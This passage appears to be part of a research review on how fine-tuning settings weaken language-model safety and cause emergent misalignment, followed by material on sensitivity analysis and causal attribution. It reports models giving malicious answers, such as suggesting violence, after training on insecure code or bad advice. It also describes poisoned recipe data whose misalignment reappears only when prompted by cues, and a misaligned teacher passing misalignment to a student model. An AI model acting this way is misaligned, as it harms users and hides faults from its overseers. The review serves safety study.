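The last explanation is that the model forgets what it learned in safety training. Guo and colleagues argue that the knowledge remains and fine-tuning breaks only its link to the output. Their best evidence is that 10 safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless ones. They also copied the safe model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence because the model computes its next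 word directly from that layer, so copying the activations would restore the preference almost regardless of the cause. After 5,000 examples, full training had also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, from 69% to 28%. Guessing would score about 25%, so ordinary forgetting is hard to rule out at that point.

These explanations overlap, and no study here varied all of them together. To help separate them, an experiment could draw the learning rate, number of updates, dataset and starting model at random for each run, and record how far the weights moved.

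### When safer settings cost accuracy

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the higher learning rate usually gave both better task accuracy and more harmful answers, so a team that chooses its learning rate by task accuracy alone will tend to choose the less safe rate.

Kim and colleagues' safer settings had mixed effects on the model's usefulness, although they describe the settings as preserving it. On a test of instruction following scored from 1 to 10, the safer settings raised the score from 4.5 to 4.9 after training on Dolly and lowered it from 5.0 to 4.7 after training on Alpaca. On complicated but harmless prompts, the Dolly model's score fell from 80.5 to 74.8, and models from two other families lost 5 to 9 points. Averaging the model's weights with earlier versions during training worked better for Llama, with a harmful-answer rate of 2.5% and a score of 80.0 on the harmless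 prompts.

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes adding a safety gradient to each update. Once the safety gradient's weight exceeded 10, safety hardly improved further, while task accuracy kept falling.

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data can have very little effect on task accuracy, but the choice of examples is critical. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, which generally changed task accuracy by no more than about 2 points. For Llama 3, random examples from one public safety dataset cut the average harmful-answer rate from 20.2% to 7.5%, while random examples from another raised it to 59.2%. Their method, DataRx, picks the examples where the model's current answer is furthest from a proper refusal. It lowered the rate to 4.3% with the first dataset and 13.7% with the second. When larger shares of safety data reduced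 harmful answers, they generally also made models refuse more harmless requests.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, argue that the trade-off comes from applying the same restraint to every example and is not fundamental. Their method holds the model close to the original only on examples that look risky. They tested it mainly on harmful training data, where risky examples are easier to pick out, so their results are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Some settings, however, reduce both safety and capability. Guo and colleagues' full training on 5,000 examples left Llama less safe than LoRA did and 37 points worse on MMLU.

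An analyst can map safety and task accuracy together by counting a run as a failure if its harmful-answer rate is above one limit or its task accuracy is below another. Hornberger and Spear similarly used six conditions to define the algal bloom. If no learning rate or batch size in the sample meets both limits, the team probably needs to change the data or the training method.

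## Which fine-tuning settings produce emergent misalignment?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence to a user who wanted to make money quickly.

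In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code for the same requests did not produce emergent misalignment. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. A third control model was fine-tuned on mostly ordinary data, plus a few examples of complying with harmful requests. It complied with harmful requests far more often than the model trained on insecure code, but was much less likely to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

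Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment, and the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model. But 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to eight harmless questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure-code model.

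Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's group reproduced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. A rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix was enough to cause the effect. Turner's group also reported that the adapter's weights changed direction abruptly, within a few training steps, as the model became misaligned.

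### How a judge model labels an answer

Most of these studies use a second language model, the judge, to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows the common procedure of collecting 50 answers to each of Betley's eight questions.

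The measured rate of misalignment depends on details that papers often treat as minor. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The choice of questions also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley's group measured about 20% on the eight questions it had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The comparisons below are therefore within one paper unless stated otherwise.

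### Domain and task

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers from one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds per field. Every field produced a similar amount of misalignment, and correct answers produced none. Insecure code produced less misalignment than the wrong answers did. They attribute this gap partly to how they generated the data and partly to the code-trained model's tendency to answer in code, which the judge does not label as misaligned. Some of the apparent effect of domain therefore comes from how responses are labeled.

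Other models also show more misalignment after training on bad advice than after training on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight open models trained at identical settings averaged 18% misaligned answers after bad financial advice and 0% after insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment in 28% of model-seed combinations after insecure code, and in all 12 models after reckless medical advice. However, their test includes questions about human safety, which the models learn about directly from the medical data.

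Comparing code with advice changes both the domain and the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by crossing three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to new domains but was usually strongest on the task used in training. An analyst should therefore record domain and task as separate inputs.

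Askin and colleagues also varied the training method. They had a misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B teach a fresh copy of the original, using prompts unrelated to the teacher's harmful training data. The copy gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time after training on the teacher's filtered, harmless-looking text, 71.5% after learning to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on that text, and 67.2% when it wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. With maths problems as prompts, the rates fell to between 24.5% and 31.8%, still above the original model's 6.7%. The teacher caused these failures, so a spreadsheet that describes only the training text would leave out their cause.

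### Share of harmful data

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, while for code it appeared once 75% was insecure. Because the total was fixed, a 25% share always meant 1,500 harmful examples, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the count. At a 5% share, a feature inside the model associated with toxic characters was already more active, although the misalignment score was still 0. That activity could be used to measure how close a run came to failing.

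A low share of harmful training examples can hide misalignment rather than prevent it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Mixing in safe recipes suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment reappeared when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes. It reappeared more often when the share of harmful recipes was higher. A map based only on ordinary questions would mark such models as safe.

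Saxena found that the share of harmful examples in the training data hardly mattered when every harmful example came with the same formatting instruction. Three models trained only on harmful data gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the prompt included that instruction, and at most 1% of the time when it didn't. Adding benign data barely changed the rate with the instruction, which was 11.8% to 21.8%.

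The misalignment rate also depends on which harmful examples are in the data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the harmful examples gave a rate of up to 60%, while another 5% subset gave only 20%.

### LoRA rank

Two studies found opposite effects of LoRA rank on misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that misalignment fell from 15.8% to 3.1% of coherent prose answers as rank rose. When they trained all the weights, 0.3% of all answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for low-rank LoRA, but the learning rates differed by a factor of two. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that misalignment rose as rank increased from 4 to 128 in models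 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they ran only one seed per combination in this test.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation might reconcile the results. They argue that the easiest way for a small adapter to lower the loss on insecure code is to make the whole model more malicious, while a larger adapter can learn just the coding habit. Training all the weights on bad medical advice, which is closer to general malice, still produced about 22% misaligned answers. If they are right, the effect of rank depends on the data. But the two studies also differ in model size and in which matrices they adapted, so their disagreement does not confirm the explanation.

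Changing the rank often also changes the constant by which LoRA multiplies its added matrices. This constant is usually $\alpha/r$ or $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a separate setting. If $\alpha$ stays the same, raising the rank from 4 to 128 divides $\alpha/r$ by 32 and $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ by about 5.7.

### Learning rate and length of training

Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's fine-tuning learning rate to 3% of the default. The difference in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a 10-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. They tried only one reduced rate, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but not the learning rate at which emergent misalignment begins.

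Open models were also tested at intervals during a 40-step run. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment was not yet significant at step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had also reached 93% on average. "Safe" here means that a statistical test found no difference from the secure-code model, though the test can miss small differences. Stopping early did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared at about 39% of training progress and no model could avoid it while keeping 90% of its task performance.

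Longer training can also overcome a defence. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a constraint that held back misalignment for one epoch eventually failed in runs lasting several epochs. However, the learning rate stayed constant in the longer runs but fell to zero in the one-epoch runs.

Learning rate and training length may affect misalignment mainly by changing how well the model fits the harmful data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss. A factor map might therefore use final loss in place of learning rate and training length, but a team cannot choose the final loss before the run.

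### Model family, size and seed

The starting model makes a large difference. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Betley's group measured misalignment rates of about 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after training each on insecure code. Safety training seems to matter less, since in Wang and colleagues' experiments a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

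The effect of model size is less clear. Across GPT-4o and 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. The only open models that became misaligned on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters. But Schreiber and Goldstein chose each model's learning rate with a rule of thumb, so learning rate may have varied with size.

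Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all at the same learning rate. The rank correlation between model size and their average measure of misalignment is −0.12. On that measure, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The two Qwen3 models scored 0.24 at 8 billion parameters and 0.20 at 32 billion, and the two Gemma 3 models both scored 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest score, 0.001, but LoRA adapted the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have limited what the model could learn.

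Both results could be true if size matters only above 200 billion parameters and only for weak triggers such as insecure code. Llama-3.3-70B is consistent with this. It did not become misaligned with either of Schreiber and Goldstein's seeds, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests.

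The weakest part of the evidence is the small number of random seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 11 open models with two seeds each; two models were misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset. Even the three seeds in Nghiem and colleagues' main experiments are too few to estimate a failure probability.

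### How answer length produced a false result

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can become misaligned again after recovering from misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe answers. They tried a single rank-1 LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA on many matrices. These two setups also differed in $\alpha$ and learning rate, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of rank. Every 25 steps, they applied the usual label to 50 answers to each of the eight questions.

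Fine-tuning on risky advice made the model misaligned. Fine-tuning on about 40 safe examples then seemed to realign it, and another round of risky advice had little effect. However, Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could make the recovered model misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the loss of protection against further risky advice is the clearer result.

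They also looked for the abrupt transition by measuring how sharply the adapter's weights changed direction. They found one spike, around step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment did not rise at that point. In later phases the measure went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse. They tested only one model and do not say how many seeds they used.

Unrecorded answer length can distort a failure map in the same way. Suppose a team has 100 fine-tuning runs on finance and 100 on medicine, each using a mix of harmful and safe answers. The domain has no effect, but runs with long safe answers fail 5% of the time and runs with short ones fail 45% of the time. If 90 of the finance runs and 10 of the medical runs used long safe answers, 9 finance runs and 41 medical runs would fail. Medicine would then account for 82% of the failures and 39% of the healthy runs, a gap far too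 large to be due to chance. Adding more runs drawn in the same way would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The team could find the mistake by comparing runs with equally long safe answers, but only if it had recorded the lengths.

### What replicates

Despite these doubts, several groups have reproduced the basic effect, including Rao and colleagues themselves. Drake and Eberstadt repeated Betley's experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, close to the original 4.7%. Saxena found rates of 9.5% to 23.5% in three model families, although one family was trained for three epochs and the others for one. Domingues and colleagues trained matched models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed close to zero misalignment.

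A misalignment rate of a few per cent means little without such a control, because fine-tuning on harmless data can produce one. Gupta and colleagues got 5.9% misaligned answers after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after fine-tuning it on crude toilet humour.

Recovery also replicates. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1% with 35 small training steps on secure code, and Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any domain and task worked. Rao and colleagues' result raises doubts about how little data recovery takes and how long it lasts. The abrupt transition has the weakest support, since Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce it and failed.

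### A factor-mapping study

None of these studies varied all the inputs together. A team could do so with 600 short LoRA runs, drawing every input independently:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Instruct at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Harmful data | Insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice |
| Share of harmful examples | 0% to 100%, evenly |
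| LoRA rank | 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, with $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ fixed |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000003 to 0.0003, evenly on a log scale |
| Examples seen in training | 500 to 24,000, evenly on a log scale |
| Length of harmful answers | About 100 or 300 tokens |
| Length of safe answers | About 100 or 300 tokens, chosen separately |

Every run uses a batch size of 16 and draws on a pool of 6,000 examples. Each run gets a new seed, and 100 randomly chosen settings get a second run with another seed to estimate how much of the outcome depends on the seed.

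Each model answers the 48 questions that Betley's group fixed in advance, ten times in plain form and ten times with a cue from the training domain. A run fails if more than 6% of its coherent answers to either version are misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues used the same limit, which is just above the misalignment rates that Gupta and colleagues got from harmless data. Runs with mostly incoherent answers form a third group, separate from passes and failures. In total the judge scores 672,000 answers, fewer than the million or more in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. The team should keep all the answers so it can apply other judges and limits later.

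The analysis has four steps:

1. Compare each input between failing and non-failing runs. If 120 runs fail, a numerical input needs a Smirnov statistic of about 0.17 to stand out from chance after correction for eight inputs.
2. Repeat the comparison within each type of harmful data, and fit a classification tree to look for other interactions.
3. Add two combined columns, the number of harmful examples seen and the learning rate times the number of updates, and check whether a limit on either can replace separate limits.
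4. Use PRIM on 450 of the runs to find a box with a high failure rate, then measure its coverage and density on the other 150.

The map would test several published results:

| Published result | What the map should show if it holds |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: code needs a larger harmful share than health advice | Failures begin at a higher share for code than for medicine |
| Drake and Eberstadt: higher rank reduces misalignment from code | Failing code runs have lower ranks than healthy ones |
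| Nghiem and colleagues: higher rank increases misalignment | Failing runs have higher ranks, at least in the 7B and 8B models |
| Schreiber and Goldstein: misalignment from code comes late | Failing code runs saw more examples than failing medical runs |
| Zhang and colleagues: misalignment follows training loss | At equal loss on the same data, learning rate makes no difference |
| Domingues and colleagues: no clear effect of size | The three Qwen2.5 models fail about equally often |
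| Rao and colleagues: answer length matters | The lengths differ between failing and healthy runs |

The last row tests only whether answer length affects the onset of misalignment. To test recovery, the team would train the failing models on safe answers of either length, then on harmful answers again. Full fine-tuning would need its own runs at several learning rates. The team can't use models this small to test the suspected effect of size above 200 billion parameters.

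## How far does a failure map depend on the analyst's choices, and what does it explain?

The study proposed above for emergent misalignment sets a range for every input and a 6% limit on misaligned answers. Another team could choose different ranges and a different limit and rank the inputs differently, even if its models behaved in exactly the same way.

### Changing the range of one input

In the gradient-descent example, where a run diverges if $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, both inputs ranged over a factor of 1,000 and both had a $D$ of about 0.51. If the analyst samples learning rates only up to 0.1, so that $\log_{10}\eta$ runs from −3 to −1 instead of from −3 to 0, the two $D$ values differ even though the rule for failure is the same.

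With $u = \log_{10}\eta + 3$ and $v = \log_{10}\lambda$, the sample now fills a rectangle with sides of 2 and 3. The failures still fill the corner where $u+v > 3.301$, but the short sides of that triangle have shrunk from 2.699 to 1.699. The failure rate is therefore

$$p = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.699^2}{2\times 3} \approx 0.241.$$

Each gap between the cumulative curves is again widest where the failure probability equals $p$. For the learning rate, this is at about 0.0105. At or below this value are 51.1% of all runs and 18.0% of the failing runs, so $D = (0.511-0.180)/0.759 \approx 0.44$. For the curvature, it is at about 61, where the shares are 59.4% and 8.0%, so $D \approx 0.68$. The first-order Sobol' indices of the pass/fail label also diverge.

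| Learning rates sampled | Runs that fail | $D$ for $\eta$ | $D$ for $\lambda$ | First-order index for $\eta$ | First-order index for $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 1 | 40% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 24% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Curvature matters more than learning rate for the runs in the second row, because curvature varies by a factor of 1,000 in those runs and learning rate by a factor of only 100.

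Removing the highest learning rates from the sample does not change the risk at the learning rates that remain. A third of the runs at 0.02 still diverge, because the range of curvatures is the same. But the risk at a curvature of 100 falls from 57% to 35%, because runs with that curvature no longer include the highest learning rates. So a statement like "35% of runs with this curvature fail" is incomplete without the ranges of the other inputs.

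The infection model that Ratto and colleagues studied shows a larger change. In this model, the infection dies out if the product of an infection coefficient and a contact coefficient is small enough compared with the recovery and death rates. Ratto and colleagues changed only the distribution of the contact coefficient.

| Average contact coefficient | Runs in which the infection dies out | $D$, contact | $D$, infection | $D$, recovery | $D$, death |
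|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1% | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.048 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.013 | 57% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

When people meet often, the infection dies out only if the infection coefficient is very small, below about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that coefficient has by far the highest score. When most contact coefficients are close to 0, the contact coefficient takes over. Two epidemiologists with different assumptions about contact would name different leading factors for the same disease. (The recovery and death rates enter the model in the same way and have the same distribution, so the difference between 0.36 and 0.40 is just sampling noise.)

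### Why a common scale does not help

*Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* converts every input to a common uniform scale from 0 to 1. The result still depends on the range the analyst chose, because the conversion uses the distribution the analyst sampled from.

In the gradient-descent example, let $a$ and $b$ be the learning rate and curvature, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A run fails if $3a + 3b > 3.301$ with the wide learning-rate range, and if $2a + 3b > 3.301$ with the narrow one. The narrower range still affects the result, because it gives $a$ a smaller coefficient. With that range, $D$ stays at 0.44 for the learning rate and 0.68 for curvature. Rescaling removes only the effect of an input's units on kernel scores.

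Newman and colleagues note that most sampling designs start on a scale from 0 to 1 and then stretch each input to its range. They still found the choice of ranges to be one of the most critical steps. With a crop model, they adjusted the limits on some parameters after seeing runs with an implausible amount of leaf. That is sensible for studying ordinary crops, but narrowing the ranges until the bad runs disappear would be a mistake in a failure map because it removes the failures the analyst wants to study.

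No range is neutral, so the best choice is probably one that covers the settings the team might really use. Newman and colleagues also pass on a recommendation from a 2016 paper by Paleari and Confalonieri to do a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis" by collecting the ranges that other people have used, drawing many sets of ranges from them, and repeating the analysis for each set. Newman and colleagues had too little literature to do this for their own three models.

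If the training runs were sampled at random, a team can test the effect of narrowing a range without new runs. For example, if it has 1,000 runs with learning rates up to 1, about 667 of them have rates up to 0.1, and analysing only those reproduces the second row of the first table. Widening a range does require new runs. *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) proposes an index of how much the relative importance of inputs differs between regions, and tests whether the index depends on how many regions the analyst uses.

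### Limits that mark a change and limits that don't

The other big choice is how to define failure, though in the gradient-descent example the exact limit on the loss hardly matters. If a run fails when its loss after 100 steps is above its starting value, the boundary is at $\eta\lambda = 2$ and 40.5% of runs fail. Raising the limit to a million times the starting value moves the boundary only to about 2.07 and lowers the share of failing runs to 40.0%. Runs start to diverge at $\eta\lambda = 2$, so any reasonable limit gives nearly the same boundary.

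A quantity can also pass smoothly through a limit that marks a real change. In the chemical reactor, the eigenvalues vary smoothly with the control gains, but when the real part of one crosses 0, small disturbances stop dying away and the reactor begins to oscillate persistently.

Other limits divide a smooth quantity at a value where its behavior does not change. Ratto and colleagues set several exercises of this kind, each with two normally distributed inputs. In the sum below, the second input has three times the standard deviation of the first, while in the product both inputs have the same distribution.

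| Output | Limit for failure | $D$, first input | $D$, second input | Values most common among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Above 0 | 0.23 | 0.79 | High |
| Sum | Highest 5% | 0.40 | 0.93 | High |
| Product | Above −1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | Middle |
| Product | Above 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No pattern |
| Product | Above 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Extreme |

For the sum, changing the limit changes the scores but not the ranking or the direction. For the product, the scores are almost the same at limits of −1 and 1, but values near 0 are the ones to avoid when the limit is −1 and the safest when it is 1. An analyst who compared only the rankings would miss this reversal.

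A histogram of the output helps to tell the two situations apart. If few runs lie near the limit, moving it changes few labels. Harmful-answer rates after fine-tuning often have no gap around the limit, and in the eight runs by Qi and colleagues, raising the limit from 30% to 35% cut the learning rate's share of the label's variance from 100% to 33%. A company may still have a good reason to set the limit at 30%, such as a promise to a customer. The map then shows which settings push the rate above the limit, but it isn't evidence that models behave in a fundamentally different way above 30%.

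We would therefore repeat the analysis at several limits and report which conclusions hold at all of them. The team should choose its main limit before looking at the results, or it may pick the one that gives the neatest map. It should then compare across limits which inputs stand out from chance, how the leading inputs rank, and where in their ranges the failures lie. For example, it might report that high learning rates are over-represented among failures at every limit from 3% to 12%, but that batch size stands out from chance only at 6%.

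A stricter definition of failure leaves fewer failures, so a rise in $D$ at an extreme limit may be noise. Agreement between limits rules out a result that exists only because of the limit the analyst chose, but it is not independent confirmation, since most runs keep the same label when the limit changes.

The same check can cover the analyst's other settings. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) varies the parameters of its own method together to find which ones matter. For a failure map, combining three ranges with three limits gives nine analyses of the same runs.

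### When a difference between the groups reflects a cause

Suppose the learning rate stands out in every one of those analyses. Whether it *causes* failures depends on how the team chose the settings.

The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention on $X$ as a change to $X$ where any resulting change in $Y$ must come through $X$. If some such intervention would change $Y$, or the probability of $Y$, then $X$ is a cause of $Y$. A variable can therefore predict $Y$ without causing it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm.

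Choosing settings at random is an intervention, just as random assignment is in a randomised experiment, the standard example. *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (Stokes, Shrier and Steele, 2023) treats simulation experiments in general as interventions on the process that generates the data. If a random-number generator picked the learning rate independently of everything else, nothing that affects the outcome can also have affected that choice. The failure rate among runs with a learning rate of 0.02 then estimates how often training would fail if the team set the learning rate to 0.02, averaged over the sampled values of the other inputs.

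That holds only for the inputs the team drew. Sharpness and attention logits develop during the run, so differences in them between the groups may be effects of the learning rate or early signs of the failure itself. It also doesn't hold for correlations within the failing group, such as the one between learning rate and curvature in the example, because neither input affects the other.

Runs from past practice are harder to interpret, because engineers had reasons for their choices. Suppose a long warm-up halves the failure rate, from 40% to 20% in deep networks and from 10% to 5% in shallow ones. Suppose also that engineers know deep networks are fragile, so they use a long warm-up for 90% of deep networks and 10% of shallow ones.

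| Past runs | Deep networks | Shallow networks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long warm-up | 36 of 180 fail | 1 of 20 fails | 18.5% fail |
| Short warm-up | 8 of 20 fail | 18 of 180 fail | 13% fail |

In these logs, the runs with a long warm-up fail more often. If the team had assigned warm-up at random, 12.5% of the runs with a long warm-up would have failed, compared with 25% of the others. The real effect of warm-up therefore appears in the logs with the wrong sign. In the fine-tuning example, unrecorded answer length could instead make domain appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

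Comparing networks of equal depth fixes the problem if depth was the engineers' only reason for using a long warm-up. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) estimates first-order Sobol' indices by fitting a supervised model to existing data, which solves the problem of missing runs without a designed sample. A better estimator like this isn't enough by itself, because a model fitted to the logs above would still associate a long warm-up with failure unless depth was also an input.

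### Would another setting have saved this run?

Even a perfect random sample of runs supports only claims about the whole population of runs, such as "learning rate matters for whether training diverges". After an expensive failure, people usually want to know about one run, such as whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the failure or what mechanism caused it, and answering those questions requires different evidence.

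Woodward's account covers the first two claims, about the population and about saving a run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation on his account combines a true causal generalisation with the actual conditions, and must also show how the outcome would differ under other conditions. For example, a run with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 30$ diverges because their product is 3. At a learning rate of 0.06, the product would have been 1.8 and the run would have converged.

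It would also have converged with the learning rate left at 0.1 and a curvature of 18. The two inputs play the same role in the rule, so cutting either by more than a third is enough. For every failure in the example, any proportional cut in the learning rate that would have saved the run would also have saved it if applied to the curvature instead. The map alone therefore can't be used to decide which input is to blame. A tenfold cut in the learning rate would have prevented 60% of the failures, and a tenfold cut in the curvature would have prevented the same failures. These percentages aren't shares of responsibility, so they need not add up to 100%.

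One way to break the tie is to ask which value was more dangerous in general. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tests a suspected cause for necessity and for sufficiency separately. In this run, both values were necessary for the failure. We can roughly measure sufficiency by combining each value with random values of the other input. A learning rate of 0.1 leads to failure 57% of the time and a curvature of 30 only 39% of the time, which suggests that the learning rate is more to blame. But if the analyst samples learning rates only up to 0.1, the 39% falls to 9%, even though the run is the same. The comparison therefore depends partly on the choice of range. An engineer may reasonably blame the learning rate because she can change it, or because 0.1 is unusually high for that kind of network, but neither reason comes from the map.

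Generalisations also hold over different ranges of conditions. Hooke's law, the Encyclopedia's example, describes a spring only up to a certain stretch. "Runs with a learning rate above 0.033 fail more often than average" depends on the sampled curvatures, while "runs fail when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2" is true on a parabola for any range of either input. An analyst can use the second statement to answer more questions about what would have happened with different inputs, which is a good reason to look for combined inputs rather than stop at a ranking.

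When the outcome also depends on the seed, failure rates usually give only a range for the chance that a different setting would have prevented a particular run's failure. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this chance the probability of necessity. Suppose 50 of 100 seeds fail at a high learning rate and 10 of the same 100 fail at a low one. At most 10 of the 50 could also fail at the low rate, so the chance that the low rate would have prevented a failure picked at random from the 50 is at least 80%. It could be as high as 100%, if the 10 seeds that fail at the low rate all trained well at the high rate.

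If lowering the rate never makes a healthy seed fail, the answer is exactly 80%. That assumption does not always hold. In one case, Farid's small transformer trained successfully at a learning rate of 2.47 but diverged at 1.68. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples by Judea Pearl showing that such probabilities cannot in general be determined exactly. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a harmful-answer rate. It derives bounds without first dividing the outcome into categories, which would lose information.

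Most of this theory comes from fields such as medicine, where researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. A training team can repeat a failed run with the same seed and data order but a lower learning rate. Near a fractal boundary, however, almost any change might make the run succeed. The team should therefore also repeat it with a trivial change, such as changing the original learning rate by one part in a million. If that run also succeeds, the success at the lower rate is little evidence that the original learning rate caused the failure.

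*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) separates explaining a past outcome from estimating effects that can guide future interventions. The team can use the failure rates of 50% and 10% to choose settings for the next run without answering the question about the old run.

### What made this run fail?

A rerun that succeeds at a lower learning rate doesn't show why the original run failed. A high learning rate can destroy a run by making the attention logits grow, by making the output logits drift, or by pushing the weights out of a valley in the loss that is too narrow, and lowering the rate may prevent all three.

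To test a mechanism, the team has to intervene on a step between the setting and the failure. It could restart from a checkpoint saved before the loss rose, keep the high learning rate, and cap the attention logits. If this run trains without failing and a restart without the cap fails again, growth in the logits probably contributed to the failure. Several restarts of each kind would be better than one.

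If the capped run fails anyway, the attention logits may still have caused the original failure. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. For example, attention logits might wreck a run at step 3,000 that drifting output logits would otherwise have wrecked at step 5,000. Capping the attention logits would then only delay the failure, even though they caused the original one.

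*Causation and Manipulability* addresses this problem by holding the backup cause at its actual, inactive state while varying the suspected one. Geneticists do this when a second gene takes over after they switch off the first. The training team could penalise large output logits in every restart to prevent the later failure, then compare restarts with and without the cap on attention logits. A map of settings cannot replace this experiment, because the learning rate is the same in all the restarts.
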